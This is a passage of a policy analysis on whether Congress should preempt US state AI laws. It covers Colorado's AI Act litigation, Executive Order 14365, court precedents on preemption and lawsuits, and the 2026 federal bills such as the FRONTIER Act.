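Frazier argued that AI is different from pork because California's law hadn't forced pork producers to change their whole process or the nature of their product. "[A] pig is a pig," he wrote, but a model trained under one state's rules will differ from one trained under another's. With only one model for the whole country, one state's demands might delay it or keep it from everyone else.

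This would be a serious argument against a state law that told developers how to train a model. It applies poorly to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which let a company train one model however it likes if it publishes its safety practices and reports incidents. California also has a stronger connection to AI developers than it had to pig farmers, because several leading AI companies, including Google, Meta and Anthropic, have their headquarters there. Much of what SB 53 regulates therefore happens in the state.

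Frazier seems to have doubted that existing law was enough, since he asked Congress to give people in other states a new right to sue over state AI laws that reach beyond the state's borders. *Ross* mainly undercuts the suggestion that the Constitution already forbids such laws. It doesn't prevent Congress from creating the new right to sue.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado came closest to testing these arguments in court. In May 2024 Governor Polis signed SB 205, a law meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems in important decisions such as hiring and lending. He warned at the time that it would "create a complex compliance regime" for companies that build or use AI. In 2025 legislators tried to scale the law back, couldn't agree on how, and delayed it until June 2026.

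Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). Three days later, the court blocked enforcement completely. Jung, a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, called this the department's first win against a state AI law.

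The win didn't settle the constitutional question. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notices to consumers. No court had yet ruled on the suits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

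Colorado's experience supports Thierer's view that a state can pass an AI law too complicated to apply. The governor who signed the law thought it was too complicated, and legislators twice backed away from it. But the state replaced the law without any order from Congress, though under pressure from the lawsuits. MultiState found that no other state enacted a similar bill on AI discrimination in 2025, and that Republican governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the one that came closest, in Virginia.

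### Overriding state law without Congress

The Justice Department became involved in Colorado under Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The order required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. A leaked draft had named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the final order left it out.

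The department set up its task force on 9 January 2026. The Commerce Department was supposed to list the onerous state laws by 11 March but still hadn't done so by late June, according to Jung. The delay held up the Federal Communications Commission, which was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models once the list was out. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that the commission has the legal power to override state AI laws.

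The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its power to punish deceptive business practices would override state AI laws. On 1 July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The proposed statement described a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", although Colorado had replaced the act seven weeks earlier.

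EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", and the group told the FTC that the commission lacks that authority too. EPIC is right that an executive order can't cancel a state statute. The order can direct government lawyers to challenge state laws in court, but they still need to show that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal one.

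The FTC has a somewhat better argument, because courts can find that a state law conflicts with a federal statute the commission enforces. But a policy statement only gives the commission's view of that statute, which judges don't have to accept. At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a law.

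## What would protect people if Congress overrode state AI laws?

Thierer said at the hearing that existing law and the courts would protect people, with federal agencies watching the most capable models. Richards and several Democratic members doubted that this would be enough.

### Harms nobody has foreseen

In *Written Testimony of Professor Neil Richards* (2025), Richards called broad preemption reckless in the legal sense, meaning that Congress would be disregarding an obvious risk. He argued that AI will certainly do harm but that nobody can yet say how, so states must stay free to respond. He pointed to chatbots that may have encouraged young people to kill themselves, and to court filings that cite invented cases. He also doubted that Congress could limit a ban on state rules to AI. Companies are building AI into almost every computer system, he wrote, so the ban could reach "anything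 people do using a computer".

He expected Congress to leave gaps because it had left them before. It never passed a general privacy law, and states wrote their own rules, including an Illinois law that stops employers from demanding workers' social media passwords.

Thierer replies that general laws cover new harms without amendment, and Richards partly supported him. Richards told Hank Johnson of Georgia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, that judges can adapt old rules to new inventions, as they did when they developed negligence law during industrialization. But he also wanted states to be able to write AI-specific laws, and gave the invented citations as a case where general laws fall short. That example is weak, since judges have already fined lawyers for such filings under ordinary court rules. A stronger example would be a rule on what a chatbot must do when a user talks about suicide,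 because a negligence suit can win damages after a death but gives companies little guidance beforehand.

Frazier replied by citing Brandeis, who praised states as laboratories for experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". Frazier said a state that changes how companies train AI puts the whole country at risk. That objection doesn't apply to rules on how people use AI, where Richards most wanted states to lead.

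Richards and Thierer both argue from uncertainty. "Now is the time to learn rather than act in a hasty way," wrote Richards, who wants Congress to wait while the states experiment. Thierer argues similarly for a learning period in which the states would wait while the technology develops. The choice depends partly on which mistakes are easier to undo. Colorado replaced its own AI law within two years, while a federal ban would last until it expired or Congress changed it. Thierer says Congress can revisit the scope of preemption. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, suspected that some AI companies wanted preemption because they knew they could stall Congress afterwards, though she offered no evidence.

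### Preemption without a replacement

Raskin objected that a moratorium removes state law and puts nothing in its place. Congress eventually passed national laws on wages and pollution, he said, but it would have made no sense to abolish the states' own laws on child labour or dirty water first. He was open to a national AI law that worked, but he feared "imposing a legislative vacuum on the country", according to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript.

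The two sides were close on this point. Issa had already agreed that Congress shouldn't override state laws without replacing them. Richards, who opposed only broad preemption, reminded Raskin that Congress can set a national standard and still let states go further.

The closest precedent for blocking state laws without replacing them is the Internet Tax Freedom Act. Its ban on new internet access taxes first ran for three years, as StateScoop noted, while a commission set up by Congress studied the subject. But the act cost states some revenue without removing anyone's protection against injury, and it let states that already taxed internet access keep doing so for years.

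Thierer also cites the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". Congress was ending federal control of fares and routes and didn't want states to impose their own, so it removed this kind of regulation at both levels without replacing it. But federal regulators still controlled aircraft safety and could still punish airlines for unfair practices.

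The Telecommunications Act of 1996 is mostly a precedent for replacing state rules with federal ones. It stopped states from shutting companies out of the telephone business, but it required established companies to connect rivals to their networks and let states keep neutral rules that protect consumers and public safety. One part of the act, Section 230, is an exception. It bars most state-law claims against websites over what their users post and created no federal claim in their place. At the hearing, Ben Cline, a Virginia Republican, asked whether Congress should avoid repeating the "broad safe harbors" of the early internet.

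Thierer's railroad example supports Raskin's position. Thierer quotes a federal statute that requires railroad safety laws to be "nationally uniform to the extent practicable", but the same section lets a state regulate railroad safety until the federal government issues a rule on the subject.

Congress has been willing to leave gaps on taxes, fares and online speech. But on aircraft and railroad safety, it kept federal regulators in charge or let states act until those regulators did.

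### Could injured people still sue?

Megan Garcia, who attended the hearing, was suing the chatbot company Character Technologies and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Johnson warned that overriding state AI laws would also override the common-law negligence and product liability rules behind such suits unless Congress said otherwise. He cited the 2008 Supreme Court case *Riegel v. Medtronic*.

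Issa asked Frazier whether common law would survive unless Congress expressly overrode it. Frazier said it would, "absent very clear language". But in *Riegel*, the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit by reading the ordinary word "requirements" in a federal statute to include common-law duties.

A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment, and he and his wife sued the manufacturer under New York common law. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter before it went on sale. A federal statute, 21 U.S.C. 360k(a), forbids states to impose on a medical device "any requirement" that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The clause doesn't mention lawsuits, but the Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that a common-law duty is a "requirement" because a verdict against the manufacturer would in effect require a different product.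 Patients can still sue a company for breaking the federal rules.

Thierer quotes this clause in a footnote as an example of Congress protecting a national market, but he doesn't mention *Riegel*. So one of his models for preemption is a law that stops some injured people from suing, although he told Issa there would be "a lot of ongoing lawsuits" over AI.

Thierer didn't ask Congress to copy the clause, and the result would depend on the words Congress chose. His phrase, "state regulations", is narrower than "any requirement". In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed a suit over a boat engine that had no propeller guard, partly because the federal boating law overrode only a state "law or regulation".

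People's ability to sue would also depend on how strictly the federal government regulated AI. Riegel lost because regulators had reviewed the catheter in detail. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed a suit over a pacemaker that had reached the market after a lighter review. If NIST's standards for AI stayed voluntary, a clause like 360k(a) would block few suits, because there would be few federal requirements for a verdict to conflict with. A clause that banned state "requirements" whether or not a federal one existed would be much worse for people like Garcia.

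The airline law raises a similar problem for consumer protection. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court read the law's phrase "related to" so broadly that state attorneys general couldn't use their general consumer laws against misleading fare advertisements. Thierer wants Congress to override state regulations "related to AI frontier labs and models", but he also lists consumer protection among the laws that would survive.

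Congress could back Thierer's assurance with a savings clause stating that the act leaves common-law claims and generally applicable state laws in force. The clause would need careful wording. Federal car safety law had a savings clause for common-law liability, but in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court still blocked a suit over a missing airbag. It ruled, five to four, that a verdict against Honda would have conflicted with a federal rule that gave carmakers a choice of safety equipment. An AI law could add that a verdict doesn't conflict with federal policy merely because it requires more than a federal standard does.

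In 2007, Congress amended the preemption clause in the railroad statute after courts dismissed suits over a 2002 train derailment that released toxic ammonia in Minot, North Dakota. People can now sue a railroad for breaking a federal safety rule or failing to follow a safety plan that federal rules required it to write. The same approach would suit AI laws that require developers to publish safety plans and follow them.

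### The capacity of NIST and CAISI

Lofgren made the practical objection that staff cuts had left NIST unable to take on more work. Thierer conceded part of this by requesting more funding.

The sums involved are small. Congress had appropriated $15 million for CAISI when Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft AI law in June 2026. Their draft would authorize $100 million a year and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says the draft would also move CAISI out of NIST and give it a "quasi-regulatory role". CAISI would license private organizations to assess the largest developers, which would reduce its own staff's work.

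But an authorization only permits Congress to spend the money later. If preemption took effect at once and the money never came, states would lose their rules while CAISI still had its old budget. Congress could prevent this by delaying preemption until CAISI was ready, but Thierer's statement doesn't include that safeguard.

### The federal proposals of 2026

The White House's framework of 20 March 2026 asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* lists seven priorities in the framework, including protecting children. Broadband Breakfast reported that EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The framework made recommendations, so its effect on lawsuits would depend on how Congress wrote them into law.

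Senator Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, drafted her own bill. It would override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk but expressly preserve common law, according to the National Law Review. That fits her position in 2025, when she wanted federal protections before she would accept preemption.

Obernolte and Trahan's draft of 4 June, the Great American AI Act, would stop states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI. This resembles Thierer's division between development and use, but Frazier and others had proposed the same division, so it doesn't show that Thierer influenced the draft.

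The draft gave more protection than Thierer had asked for. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents, and submit to outside audits. State attorneys general could help enforce these duties. The draft also expressly preserved product liability claims and other common-law remedies, which answers Johnson's objection.

The draft would not have replaced every rule it removed. California requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. The draft would have overridden part of that law in favour of voluntary NIST standards. It would also have ended California's requirement that developers of any size publish summaries of their training data.

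The draft quickly drew opposition. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned the states' floor "into a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call (2026). Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. On 16 June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to drop the preemption clause. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) describes fears in Massachusetts that the plan could severely weaken state data privacy laws. Those fears were probably exaggerated, because Trahan's office had listed consumer privacy laws among those the draft would preserve.

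According to Whitford (2026), in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*, the sponsors narrowed the clause in response to such criticism. Their new bill, the FRONTIER Act, came out on 23 July and covers only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The word "new" could be read as sparing laws already in force, such as SB 53, though the sponsors said they wanted a uniform national standard.

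| | Thierer's targeted plan | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules overridden | Rules on frontier models, and bias audits or assessments of AI development | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| Time limit | None stated | Three years | None mentioned in the sponsors' announcement |
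| Federal duties in return | Optional "light-touch" rules | Safety plans, audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Risk frameworks, audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, varying with the developer's size |
| State law preserved | Generally applicable law, but no draft clause | Generally applicable law, common-law remedies, and rules on deployment and use | Generally applicable law, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and state purchasing |

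The FRONTIER Act also supplies the enforcement power that Thierer left vague. The Commerce Department could issue emergency orders suspending the deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) puts the penalty at up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order.

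In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed some of the changes but still objected to the preemption clause. The group also complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. State whistleblower laws might fill that gap, since whistleblowing isn't one of the three areas closed to the states.

### Trahan's call for a floor

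On 19 November, sixteen days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, Trahan released a new outline of the bill. The outline replaces the limit on state duties with floor preemption, so state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. She hadn't released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

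A federal floor that states could exceed would reverse what Thierer wanted from preemption. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would still apply, and another state could set a 24-hour one. Developers would again have to satisfy the strictest large state, which Thierer calls the "Sacramento Effect." A floor would raise standards in states that have no frontier law, but it would bring little uniformity to companies that already follow the rules in California and New York.

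For the opponents at the hearing, a federal minimum standard that states could exceed would solve more problems than it would create. People wouldn't be left without protection, and states could still respond to harms that Congress hadn't foreseen. The Fair Labor Standards Act, which Raskin gave as an example, works this way, since states can set a minimum wage above the federal one.

But AI rules are harder to rank than wages. A shorter deadline is plainly stricter, but a state might require a different kind of audit that finds some dangers and misses others. Unless the bill specifies who decides which law is "more protective", courts would have to decide.

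### Thierer's view in 2026

Thierer had objected to federal floors before Trahan proposed hers. In June, he and Withrow criticized trading preemption for online safety bills, partly because the deal could add "a new set of regulatory floors at the federal level". The bills reportedly included the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blackburn had wanted Congress to pass before it blocked state laws. The R Street Institute article objects that the act would make platforms answer for harms as vague as "anxiety". It also opposes a bill requiring app stores to verify every user's age, because it says courts have found such mandates unconstitutional.

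Thierer therefore wouldn't support every bill that overrides state AI laws. He wants preemption broad enough to give companies one set of rules, but he won't accept what he considers censorship to get it. This makes a deal harder, because he opposes some of the federal protections that might win over Blackburn and many Democrats.

In the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicted that a Democratic Congress would prefer investigations to comprehensive AI legislation, so the patchwork of state AI laws would grow. He expected more state rules on chatbots, deepfakes and pricing algorithms, and a new group of laws on robots.

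Even governors Thierer had quoted in 2025 added to the patchwork of state AI laws. Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026, although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it because it would create "a fragmented regulatory environment". New York Governor Kathy Hochul had already approved her state's RAISE Act.

Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, agrees that the elections won't end the patchwork but thinks they could bring a federal standard. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July, and its sponsors were still rewriting it at the end of November. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, they will have to reintroduce it. Axios suggested in June that a Democratic House would probably start from the party's own framework instead. Thierer's forecast was about comprehensive legislation,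 so Congress could pass a narrow law on frontier models without proving him wrong. Such a law would leave most state rules on chatbots, deepfakes and pricing in place.
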